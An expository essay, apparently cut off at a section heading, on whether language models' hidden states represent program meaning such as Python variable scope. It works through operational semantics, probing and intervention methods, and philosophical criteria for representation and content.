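# What counts as semantic content in neural network representations of code

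## Programs, their meaning and the internal states of a network

In the study of neural networks that process code, the semantic content of an internal state is what it represents about a program's meaning, beyond how the program is written. Such a network turns source code into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce a prediction, such as the next word of the code. Some researchers hold that these lists come to represent facts about the program's meaning, such as the value of a variable at one moment of a run or which of several variables called `x` a line refers to. The rival view is that a network trained only to predict text learns only regularities of wording. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on programs for a simulated robot to test the rival view.

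Programs suit the question better than English sentences do, because their meaning has exact definitions. But "the meaning of a program" can refer to several things, and a network could represent one of them without the others.

### Syntax, static semantics and run-time semantics

The syntax of a program is its written form, meaning the symbols it contains, their order and their grouping. Plotkin (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, lecture notes dating from 1981, gives the example of a line of the form `while b do c; c'`, where `c` and `c'` are commands. The string of symbols allows the loop to repeat either both commands or only `c`, and each reading corresponds to a different tree. A parser, the part of a compiler or interpreter that recovers the tree from the string, has to choose between them. Plotkin defines meanings only for the trees.

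A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what the programs of a language mean. The part called static semantics covers facts that anyone can settle without running the program, such as types. In Plotkin's small teaching languages, an expression that adds a truth-value to the number 5 is grammatical but has no type, so it makes no sense. Whether `x + x` makes sense depends on what sort of thing `x` is, which is determined by some other line, possibly far away. The context-free grammars that usually define a language's syntax cannot express this dependence, and Plotkin treats "static semantics" as another name for the "context-sensitive aspects" of a language. The border with syntax is therefore a little soft, because static semantics follows entirely from the text and the rules of the language but concerns what names and expressions stand for.

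Run-time semantics describes what happens when the program runs. Plotkin's method, small-step semantics, defines it one step at a time. Take three lines that swap the values of `x` and `y`, with `z` as a temporary holding place:

```python
z = x
x = y
y = z
```

At each moment the method needs the part of the program left to run and the store, which is a table of the variables' current values. Suppose the run starts with `x` at 5, `y` at 7 and `z` at 0.

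| Remaining program | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| `z = x`, `x = y`, `y = z` | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| `x = y`, `y = z` | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| `y = z` | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| (nothing) | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Two rules produce the steps above. Write $\sigma$ for a store and $\sigma[m/v]$ for the same store with the value of variable $v$ changed to $m$. Under the assignment rule, if the expression $e$ evaluates to $m$ in $\sigma$, then $\langle v := e, \sigma\rangle \to \sigma[m/v]$. Under the sequence rule, if one step completes the command $c_0$ and turns $\sigma$ into $\sigma'$, then $\langle c_0; c_1, \sigma\rangle \to \langle c_1, \sigma'\rangle$, so the rest of the program runs from the new store. In the first step above, `x` evaluates to 5, so the assignment rule sets `z` to 5 and the sequence rule leaves two lines to run.

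How much counts as one step is a choice. Plotkin also runs these three commands on an older kind of abstract machine, which takes eleven transitions, mostly for bookkeeping. He prefers a definition in which the only transitions are the three assignments.

A program state consists of the values of all the variables at one point of a run, and a program trace is the sequence of states from start to finish. Here the trace is (5, 7, 0), (5, 7, 5), (7, 7, 5), (7, 5, 5). None of these triples appears in the program's text, and the same text would give a different trace if the starting values were different. The single Python line `x, y = y, x` also swaps the two values, but it does so in one assignment and without touching `z`, so its trace is different. Jin and Rinard take a program's meaning to be the collection of all its traces, which is a finer notion of meaning than the relation between inputs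 and outputs.

### Which variable a name refers to

One program may contain dozens of variables called `i` or `x`, so the language needs rules that link each use of a name to the declaration it refers to. Applying those rules is called scope resolution, and it is part of static semantics. Plotkin distinguishes defining occurrences of a name, which introduce a variable, from applied occurrences, which use it. The scope of a defining occurrence is the set of applied occurrences that refer to it. Names affect a program's meaning only through these references, so renaming variables preserves the meaning as long as each use still refers to the same definition. When an inner declaration reuses the name of an outer one, it hides the outer variable over part of the program. Programmers call this shadowing, and Plotkin calls the hidden part a hole in the outer variable's scope.

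The Python documentation's *Execution model* gives Python's scoping rules. Python has no separate variable declarations, so assigning to a name declares it. A function body is a block, and so is the whole file (a module). An assignment inside a block makes the name local to that block, unless the programmer declares otherwise. A name that a block uses without defining is a free variable of the block, and it refers to the variable of that name in the nearest enclosing scope. Which scope encloses another depends on how the text nests, not on which function calls which.

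This program puts the rules to work:

```python
x = 1

def f():
    x = 2
    return g()

def h():
    x = 3
    return x

def g():
    return x

print(f())
```

The program prints 1. Its last line calls `f`, which sets a local variable `x` to 2 and then calls `g`. The body of `g` assigns nothing, so its `x` is free, and the only scope around `g` is the module, where `x` is 1. The function `h` never runs, but it contains the same line as `g`, `return x`, with `x` referring to a different variable.

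Python uses lexical (or static) scope, in which the place where a function is defined in the text determines what its free variables refer to. Under dynamic scope, the caller's environment determines this. Since `f` calls `g` while `f`'s own `x` is 2, a dynamically scoped language with the same syntax would print 2.

A reader, or a network, could also arrive at an answer by some rule of thumb about positions. "Take the nearest earlier assignment to `x`" gives 3, because `h` stands just above `g`. "Take the first assignment in the text" gives 1, which is the correct output for a bad reason. A second version of the program catches this:

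```python
def f():
    x = 2
    return g()

def h():
    x = 3
    return x

def g():
    return x

x = 1
print(f())
```

The output is still 1, and now the first assignment in the text is the 2 inside `f`.

| Rule for finding `g`'s `x` | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical scope (Python's rule) | 1 | 1 |
| Dynamic scope | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest earlier assignment in the text | 3 | 3 |
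| First assignment in the text | 1 | 2 |
| Last assignment in the text | 3 | 1 |

Only lexical scope comes out right in both columns, at least among these five. Some cruder rules survive as well. "Take the smallest number" gives 1 twice, and so does "take the assignment with no indentation". Other numbers would expose the smallest-number rule. Exposing the indentation rule takes a program with different nesting, and Hylton (2000), in *PEP 227*, the proposal that brought nested scopes to Python, has a suitable one, which he credits to Skip Montanaro. In today's spelling:

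```python
x = 1
def f1():
    x = 2
    def inner():
        print(x)
    inner()
```

Calling `f1` prints 2 because the function enclosing `inner` has its own `x`, while the module-level `x` is still 1. Under Python 2.0 the same call printed 1, because that version looked for a name among the function's own variables, then the module's, then the built-in names, and skipped any enclosing functions. The same text therefore had different arrows before and after Hylton's change. What `x` refers to depends on a rule of the language as well as the text.

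### The variable and its value

Scope resolution determines which variable a name refers to, while value binding links that variable to its value at a given moment. The value can change many times without changing which variable the name refers to. Plotkin's definitions reflect this distinction. An environment records what stays fixed about names during execution, and a store records what changes. For a name whose value can vary, the environment gives a location (a sort of abstract address), and the store gives the current contents of that location. In these terms, scope resolution determines the location a name leads to, and value binding links that location to its current contents.

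A short example from the Python documentation shows the two coming apart:

```python
i = 10
def f():
    print(i)
i = 42
f()
```

This prints 42. The documentation explains that name resolution of free variables happens at run time. The text already determines that the `i` in `f` is the module's `i`, and the caller's local variables play no part, so this is not dynamic scope. Only the value of `i` is looked up at run time, and it has changed by the time `f` is called.

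The second version of the `f`, `g` and `h` program depends on this late lookup. The module's `x` has no value when Python reaches the definition of `g`, and the program works only because `x = 1` runs before the call. If the last two lines were swapped, the arrow from `g`'s `x` would still point to the module's `x`, but that `x` would have no value at the time of the call, and Python would stop with a `NameError`. A line that never runs can also change where the arrow points. Suppose someone adds `x = 5` to the body of `g`, below `return x`. Python treats a name as local if the block assigns to it anywhere, so the arrow now points to a local `x` that has no value, and the call fails with an `UnboundLocalError`.

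The distinction matters for any claim about a network. Changing the first line of the program from `x = 1` to `x = 7` changes the output but not the scope resolution. Changing it to `x = 2` makes lexical and dynamic scope give the same output, so an observer can't tell from a correct answer which of them produced it.

### Inside a transformer

Current language models, including those that write code, are mostly transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, the units of text it operates on. A token need not be a whole word. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each model splits text in its own way, but a short name such as `x` usually fits in one token.

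The model maps each token to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the hidden states for a single token such as `x` contain 131,072 numbers in total.

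Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. In symbols, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{l}$ that of the perceptron. This running sum at a token position is the residual stream. It follows, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out, that one can always decompose a hidden state into the outputs of all the parts before it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares each stream to an addressable memory, in which different components of attention write to and read from different small regions of the vector.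 After the last layer, a final operation converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores at the last position determine what the model predicts next.

The line `return x` appears in both `h` and `g`. Both occurrences of `x` start from the same token vector, apart from any position information. To treat the `x` in `h` as a local variable and the `x` in `g` as the module's, the network has to use information from elsewhere in the program, and only attention can move that information between positions.

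Attention in these text-generating models also runs in one direction, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the second version of the program, `x = 1` comes after the whole of `g`, so the hidden states at `g`'s `x` are the same whether the text continues with `x = 1`, with `x = 7` or with nothing. No method could recover the 1 from them except by a lucky guess. At most they could encode that `g` has not assigned `x` so far, which leaves the reference open because a later line in the body of `g` could still make the name local. The full answer can only exist at positions after `x = 1`. Some older models of code attend in both directions and don't have this limit. To be testable, a claim that "the network represents the scope of `x`" must therefore include a token position and a layer.

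### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's hidden states. The simplest sort, as in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), is a logistic regression, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A researcher probing for scope would collect many programs, record the hidden state at each use of a variable, label the use "global" or "local" by the rules of the language, fit the weights on some of the programs, and measure accuracy on the others. Probing leaves the network unchanged. *PatchLens* describes observational techniques, which read internal states without altering them, as showing what a model represents, and interventional ones as showing what it uses.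 This is a convenient way to sort the tools, but it assumes that observation shows what a model represents, which is in dispute. High accuracy shows that a classifier of that kind can recover the label from the hidden states, but not whether this amounts to representation.

In an intervention, a researcher changes hidden states during a run to see how the output changes. In a common form, activation patching, the researcher records a hidden state while the model runs on one program, then runs the model on another program twice, first normally and then with the recorded state substituted at a chosen token and layer. Swapping in a state from another chosen input in this way is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the model has to state what the first version of the program prints, and the researcher replaces the state at `g`'s `x`. The replacement comes from a program in which `g` is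 defined inside `f`, the global `x` is 5 and `f`'s `x` is 6, so the correct output there is 6. If the model now answers 6, the state seems to have carried a value across. An answer of 2 would be stronger evidence about scope, because 2 occurs only in the program under test. The state would then have carried across the link to `f`'s variable, and the model would have used the value that variable holds here. If the answer stays at 1, the swap did not affect it.

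Suppose a probe correctly labels `g`'s `x` global and `h`'s `x` local on thousands of programs outside its training set. It would score nearly as well if the hidden state recorded only whether the name had been assigned since the last `def`, but it would then fail on `def g(x): return x`, where the parameter makes `x` local without an assignment. The later layers also might not use the state, whatever it records. When should we say that a hidden state represents that `g`'s `x` is global?

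## Carrying information, being used and being wrong

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate state of a network a "representation", so the hidden state at `g`'s `x` counts as one whatever it contains. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for states that help explain what a system does. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that the program prints 2, and someone explains the mistake by saying that the model represented `g`'s `x` as `f`'s variable. That explanation could be false, so we need a way to check it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria and a test for each. Hidden states represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the states can misrepresent the property.

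Harding calls these three properties building blocks rather than a definition, because rival theories of representation can each spell them out differently. She still allows experimenters to treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice.

### Harding's criteria and their tests

Harding divides the network at the hidden state under study. The upstream system turns an input $s$ into the state $h(s)$, and the downstream system turns $h(s)$ into an output. A task is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Her examples come from English grammar, but the scheme also applies to scope. The inputs can be programs like the first version of the `f`, `g` and `h` program, each followed by the question of what it prints, and the measure can be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Half of the programs define `g` outside `f`, so its `x` is the module's,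 and the other half define `g` inside `f`, so its `x` is `f`'s. The property $Z$ has two labels, "module's" and "`f`'s". The hidden state should come from a position after the end of the program, where no later line can change which `x` `g` refers to.

**Information.** The amount of information that the states carry about the property is the mutual information

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the state and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With half of the programs under each label, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. The second term is hard to calculate, but a probe puts a ceiling on it. A probe's cross-entropy loss, which is a penalty for giving the true label a low probability, cannot on average be smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the states carry at least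 0.8 bits about scope. Harding counts the criterion as met when someone can train a probe whose loss on unseen inputs falls below a chosen threshold.

A vector carries information in this sense only as one of a set of states that vary with the label, and only relative to some way of decoding them. The statement "This state represents that `g`'s `x` is global" is therefore shorthand for a claim about a family of programs.

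**Use.** To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter removes it from the state, leaves everything else in place and checks whether the model's answer gets worse. Removing it is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention must make every successful probe less certain about the property, provided the probe plausibly resembles what the later layers do. She suggests linear probes no larger than necessary. Leaving everything else in place is also difficult because the same vector carries other information, so probes for other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before. For the example program, these properties would include the spelling of the names and the value each variable holds. Harding calls a change that meets both conditions an ablate intervention.

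The ablation must also make the answer worse in the expected way. In an example Harding credits to a referee, a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the ablation moves each verb to 50%, the model was probably using information about number. If the model instead gives "was" 99%, the output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with singular and plural. In the scope case, probability should shift from the answer 1 towards 2, the value of `f`'s `x`. A preference for 17 would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else. As another check, the model should still answer 1 after the ablation when all three assignments set `x` to 1, because scope then makes no difference.

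A state misrepresents a property when it carries information about that property in general, but on one input the later layers treat the state as marking a label that the input does not have. A state that carries no information about scope, for example, is not wrong about scope. Harding's example of misrepresentation is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which BERT, an older language model, supposedly classifies as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the experimenter makes what Harding calls a correct intervention, pushing the probes' predictions towards the true label, "noun", while holding other properties fixed. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the state had misrepresented the word.

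Suppose the model answers 2 for the first version of the program, and the probes read the state as "`f`'s". The experimenter then alters the state until the probes read "module's". If the model now answers 1, the original state misrepresented the scope of `x`. The alteration could also produce this answer by accidentally overwriting the value of `f`'s `x` with 1, so a probe for that value should read 2 both before and after. An interchange intervention can't replace this test because, as Harding points out, it assumes that the state copied from another run is free of error.

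No experiment can try every probe or hold every other property fixed. Harding treats the three tests as ideals that real experiments approach more or less closely, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

### Information, usable information and used information

People often disagree over whether a network "represents" something because they mean different things by the word. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four aspects of representation. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. Information can be useful without being in a usable format, and vice versa. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object is in view, but an animal can't use it without a lot of further processing. The texture of a maze's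 walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain but be of no help in finding the exit.

Baker and colleagues build three levels from these aspects. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the state must be able to contribute to successful behaviour, because its information is relevant to a goal, easy to decode, or both. A linear probe is the typical test. At Level 3, the state must causally affect either outward behaviour or another part of the system. For a language model, this means that intervening on the state predictably changes the output. They don't rank the levels from worse to better, since researchers with different aims need different ones.

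For scope, though, Level 1 is too weak. The text of a program and the rules of Python together determine what every name refers to, so at this level the source file already represents the scope of all its variables. Processing can at best preserve that information, but it can also put it in a format from which a simple decoder can recover the answer, which is Level 2. The claim that a network has come to represent scope, and has not merely received a program that determines it, is therefore a claim at Level 2 or 3.

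Error also means different things at different levels. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of an object, but their internal states carry as much information about its location as anyone else's, so at Level 1 we have no grounds for calling those states wrong. Another example from Baker and colleagues is a brain area that responds to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, the area represents "face or face-like object" and is right both times. Its response to the outlet is an error only if we assume that the area's task is to identify people. At Level 3, a misrepresentation is a state whose effects would suit a situation other than the actual one, as when a hand closes on empty air.

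### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances, including changes the system never encounters, would not disrupt it. Yetman's list is close to Harding's but deliberately omits misrepresentation.

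Harding's case for including it runs roughly as follows.

1. We attribute representations to a system in order to explain what it does, and this includes its failures.
2. In an explanation of this kind, a failure can come from a state that is incorrect about the input.
3. So it must be possible for the states in such explanations to be incorrect.

Yetman uses a map of Toronto to argue against the link between error and failure. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably fail, while a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will reliably succeed on trips that use only highways. How a representation affects behaviour depends on the procedure that uses it. Yetman infers that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and that a list of criteria for diagnosing representations need not include the possibility of misrepresentation.

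The strength of this objection depends on the wording of the second premise. In the first version of her paper, Harding wrote that "precisely misrepresentation" explains a failure on a particular input, and the upside-down map is a counterexample to that. The revised version calls misrepresentation "one source of failure" and adds that an incorrect state usually, but not always, makes performance worse. Both maps are compatible with this, because the upside-down map is a case of failure with a different source and the highway map is a case of error that happens to do no harm. The highway example also relies on the point in dispute, because it describes a representation that is mostly wrong.

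The last step is weaker still, because removing every criterion that explains nothing by itself would leave none. Carrying information, which Yetman keeps on the list, also explains behaviour only together with a procedure that uses the information.

Yetman's second argument is that knowledge represents but cannot misrepresent, since nobody can know something false. But Harding's criterion applies to a kind of state over a range of inputs, and a state of the same kind could be wrong on some input. We would then stop calling it knowledge, but we would have no reason to stop calling it a representation.

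The upside-down map has a counterpart in code. Suppose the state correctly marks `g`'s `x` as the module's, but the later layers fetch the value of `f`'s `x`. The model answers 2, as it would if the state were wrong. But the probes already read the correct label, so an intervention to set that label would change nothing, and the experimenter knows to look for the fault in the later layers. Baker and colleagues call this misuse and count it as another kind of misrepresentation. Whatever the right name is, experimenters can use this test to tell the two failures apart, but they would have no reason to run it if their list of criteria left out misrepresentation.

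Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) raise a different objection in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concluding that Harding's third criterion is redundant for their purposes. They look for internal states that mark sentences as true or false. A model with such marks can obviously put the wrong one on a sentence, and part of testing for use is to switch the marks and see what happens. Their conclusion seems right where everyone agrees on what the marks mean, but with scope we are often still trying to find out what they mean.

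Take the cruder property from the end of the previous section, whether a name has been assigned since the last `def`, and this program:

```python
x = 1

def g(x):
    return x

print(g(5))
```

The correct output is 5, because `g`'s `x` is its parameter. A model might answer 1 while its internal state marks the `x` as the module's. That state is wrong if it is about scope, but right if it is about assignments since the last `def`, because there have been none. If a correct intervention towards "parameter" changes the answer from 1 to 5, the later layers evidently use the state to determine which variable to look up, which is a reason to count the state as an error about scope. Someone who thinks that content depends on what produces the state could reply that it accurately recorded assignments and the later layers misused it. Teleosemantic theories, which tie content to function, disagree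 on this point. It seems best to keep misrepresentation as a test, whether or not it belongs in a definition.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein require more of a belief than Harding requires of a representation. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that what we decode from the state should be mostly true on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise the decoded beliefs could not help explain why the model does well. Coherence means that the decoded beliefs should be logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. They should also stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences. Uniformity means that one decoding method should work across subjects, so that a method developed on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of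 numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. The use standard resembles Harding's criterion but is harder to test. A change from plural to singular should make a model prefer "is" to "are", whereas the effect of a new belief depends on the model's goals. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would produce different text.

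They say that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. Scope looks like a partial exception. A use of a name refers to at most one declaration, and if two uses each refer to the same declaration as a third, they refer to the same declaration as each other. A set of decoded links that breaks these rules is incoherent, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct scoping, which is one of the practical attractions Herrmann and Levinstein see in coherence. For uniformity, a probe trained on functions at the top of a file should also work on functions nested inside others.

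### Three hard cases

Suppose a linear probe reads the scope of `g`'s `x` from a state in a middle layer with 98% accuracy, but the model never uses this information, so ablating it leaves every answer unchanged. The state represents scope at Level 2 but not at Level 3. It meets Harding's first criterion, carrying information, but not her second, being used. It also fails Yetman's causal-role condition, which is meant to exclude such cases. Similarly, a street map carries information about the ink its printer had available, but it doesn't represent the ink, because drivers don't use that information to choose a route.

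A negative result of this kind can mislead, because the ablation might be incomplete or the model might use a second copy of the information stored elsewhere. Harding discusses a method that repeatedly trains linear probes and deletes what they find, and reports that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. A negative result on one task may also not extend to others, since a model could use scope when renaming a variable but not when predicting output. Harding's verdicts are always relative to a task. Yetman regards this as a drawback, because having a map of Toronto helps to explain someone's journeys between any two points in the city. The disagreement matters less if experimenters try several tasks. A state that affected only one of them would be a doubtful candidate for a general representation of scope.

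In a collection of programs where the module's variable is always `total` and `f`'s is always `x`, a state that records only the spelling of the name in `g`'s `return` line will let a probe predict scope perfectly. Erasing the spelling will hurt the model's answers. If the state holds the wrong spelling, replacing it with the right one may correct the output. The state therefore appears to pass all three of Harding's tests for scope, although it contains nothing about scope.

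The requirement to hold other properties fixed should catch it, since no intervention could change the scope label here without also changing the name. Harding accepts that if two properties go together throughout the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. In real code they don't always go together, and she also mentions testing on inputs where the properties separate. The `f`, `g` and `h` program is such an input, because every variable in it is called `x`. Over a set of programs like that, spelling carries no information about scope, so a probe on the name-tracking state does no better than chance and the state fails the first criterion. Research on frogs shows that knowing a state's causal role may not settle its content. According to Baker and colleagues, scientists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots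 and controls the snap at prey, but they still debate exactly what it represents.

**A state may be right only on familiar code.** Harding's tests use the inputs that make up the task. A probe has to succeed on programs outside its training set, but those programs come from the same collection. If the collection contains only common idioms, a state could pass every test and then fail on unusual nesting. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar failure in their earlier work on probes for truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of them negated. The probes scored above 80% on one set of common facts. Once the set included negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negations. The probes failed here, but the models might have encoded truth in a way the probes missed.

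Yetman's condition of robustness rules out a state of this kind as a representation of scope in general. Yetman contrasts robust representation with a look-up table, which stores answers and returns them. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. As evidence that a network can go beyond stored answers, Yetman cites a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello. When they retrained it without a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. Some critics reply that a network could match new inputs to old ones by resemblance. Yetman answers that the network would then be storing features of its inputs, and so would already be representing something. That may be so, but these could be features of layout, such as a `return` line two lines below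 an assignment, and a state that stores them would represent how the code is written.

A state that fails on unfamiliar programs might represent scope incorrectly in those programs, or it might represent a narrower property that coincides with scope in ordinary code. Harding notes that philosophers disagree over whether an error caused by a change in the inputs counts as misrepresentation. Which description is right depends on what gives the state its content, and none of these tests determines that.

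| Criterion | Test on the scope of `g`'s `x` | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe predicts "module's" or "`f`'s" on unseen programs | Whether the network or the probe works out the scope |
| Usable format | A simple probe, usually a linear one, is enough | Whether the later layers use the information |
| Use | Ablating the label moves the answer from 1 towards 2, with names and values held fixed | Whether the state tracks scope or another property that goes with it |
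| Misrepresentation | Correcting a state marked "`f`'s" changes the answer from 2 to 1 | Whether the state was wrong about scope or the later layers misused a record of something else |
| Robustness | The results hold on unusual programs and on other tasks | Whether a cruder rule also fits the new programs |
| Coherence | The decoded links between names and declarations are consistent with one another | Whether the links are correct, since dynamic scope is consistent too |
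| Uniformity | One probe works on many kinds of program | Whether the network uses what the probe finds |

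## What fixes the content of a state, and whether text alone can fix it

Suppose a researcher finds a number in a network's hidden state, at a position after the end of the program, that is high when `g`'s `x` is global and low when it isn't. The test programs are of two kinds. In one, `g` is a top-level function that assigns nothing, as in the first version of the `f`, `g` and `h` program, and the output is 1. In the other, `g` is defined inside `f` and sets its own `x` to 2, and the output is 2. The number is therefore also high when `g`'s `def` line has no indentation, when `g` contains no assignment to `x`, and when the likely next token is "1". The state could be about any of these four properties.

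### Why correlation cannot choose

The four properties coincide on every program in the collection, so the state carries the same amount of information about each, and no probe could do better on one than on another.

Other programs separate the properties:

| Program | `g`'s `x` is global | `g` has no indentation | No assignment to `x` in `g` | Next token is "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `g` inside an `f` that has no `x` | yes | no | yes | yes |
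| `g` inside an `f` whose `x` is 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| Top-level `g` declares `global x`, then sets it to 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Top-level `g` assigns nothing, and the module's `x` is 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |

A state that varies with the first column across all four rows is a much better candidate for representing scope. But some properties always occur together. Whenever `g`'s `x` is global, the standard Python compiler translates it into a `LOAD_GLOBAL` instruction, so a state that correlates with `x` being global correlates equally well with that instruction.

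A deeper problem is that we can't identify errors from correlation alone. If the number is also high when `g`'s `x` is a parameter, the state correlates better with "global or a parameter" than with "global", so correlation gives no grounds for calling the parameter case an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It also arises for the brain area that responds to faces and to outlets that look like faces.

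### What use, history and structure add

Theories of content are attempts to identify the relation that makes an internal state about a particular thing. The relation must not already involve meaning, or the theory would be circular. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, find broad agreement that causal information and history are both central. Some theories add structural resemblance.

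On an informational account, smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Correlations of this kind are everywhere, so such accounts usually also require that a system use the state because of what it correlates with. This requirement helps in deciding whether the state represents scope. Suppose that when the number is high, the later layers favour "1", even in a program where the module's `x` is 7. They are then using the state as an indicator of the next token. If they instead fetch whatever value the module's `x` holds, they are using the state as an indicator of scope, or of something that correlates with scope. Fetching that value gives the right answer because the `x` is global, and the missing indentation matters only as a sign of this. An informational account can therefore support scope over indentation as the state's content. It still has trouble explaining error,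 because a system can also use a state that correlates with "global or a parameter" because of that correlation.

On teleosemantic accounts, a state's content also depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of cells in the visual area V1, which natural selection kept because they detect edges. A cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents. In a network, training selects states by adjusting the weights to make the correct next token more probable. If training kept the state because it marked global variables, marking them is its function, and a high number for a parameter is an error even if it happens every time.

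A state could have the function of tracking scope even though training rewards only next-token prediction. The heart has the function of pumping blood, even though natural selection rewards only reproduction, because pumping is how hearts contributed to reproduction. In the same way, a state could have contributed to prediction by tracking scope.

But training history may not determine whether the content is scope or the absence of an assignment. If the training files hardly ever separated the two, marking either would have helped equally. Teleosemanticists disagree in the same way about the frog's response to moving dark spots, which are usually food. For Ruth Millikan, the content is the condition under which the later use succeeds, which is food for the frog and scope for the network. For Karen Neander, it is what selection shaped the state to respond to, which is something small, dark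 and moving for the frog and could be the absence of an assignment for the network. On both views, two networks with identical weights but different training files could have states with different contents, so experimenters could not settle the content by examining the network alone.

A structural account looks at how a whole set of states relate to one another. Some domains, such as colour, consist largely of relations. Red, for example, is closer to orange than to green. If the vectors for colour words stand in matching relations, they can represent the colours much as a map represents a city. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colour words, and the model did well at producing codes for others.

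In the first version of the `f`, `g` and `h` program, `x` occurs five times. It is assigned at module level, in `f` and in `h`, and used in `g` and `h`. Python's scope rules pair the use in `g` with the module-level assignment and the use in `h` with the assignment in `h`, leaving the assignment in `f` unpaired. Grouping by indentation would instead separate the module-level assignment from the other four occurrences. If the hidden states for these occurrences form two pairs and a singleton, their grouping therefore matches scope rather than indentation.

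But dynamic scope also gives two pairs and a singleton. It pairs `g`'s use with `f`'s assignment and leaves the module's assignment unpaired. We can't distinguish the two rules by this shape unless we also know which state belongs to which occurrence. Patel and Pavlick's experiments on spatial words raise the same problem. The relations among the directions fit a rotated world as well as the ordinary one, and GPT-3 could also handle rotated worlds once a few examples had linked the words to directions. For scope, the link between states and occurrences is easy to get, because each hidden state has a token position and depends causally on the text. A plausible account of the state's content would therefore combine structure with causal information, and would need history or something like it to allow for error.

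### Syntax and semantics in Searle and Rapaport

All of this assumes that a network trained on text can have states about what a program means. John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) challenges that assumption. Searle imagines himself in a room, following a manual for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle argues that the same is true of a computer running a program, because it manipulates symbols by their form alone and syntax does not suffice for semantics. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, points out that Searle treats the insufficiency of syntax as a conceptual truth about the difference between what is purely formal and what has content.

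Havlík considers the gap between syntax and semantics artificial. Even a machine that only shuffles symbols has to identify each symbol and its position, and he counts this as a minimal kind of semantic content. Searle could accept this without giving up much of his argument, because telling an `x` from a `y` doesn't require knowing which variable the `x` refers to.

William Rapaport gave a stronger reply in papers from 1995 and 2002. He argues that semantics relates symbols to the things they stand for, but a mind works only with internal representations of those things. Once the symbols and these representations are inside one system, the relations between them are relations among internal marks, which is what syntax studies. If our own understanding works like this, syntax does suffice for semantics.

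The obvious objection is that something must still connect the internal representation of a tree to trees. Rapaport's reply is stronger for variable scope than for trees, because the declaration that the `x` in `g` refers to is part of the program text, so a network that receives the whole program receives both the symbol and what it refers to.

### A learner with only the text of Java

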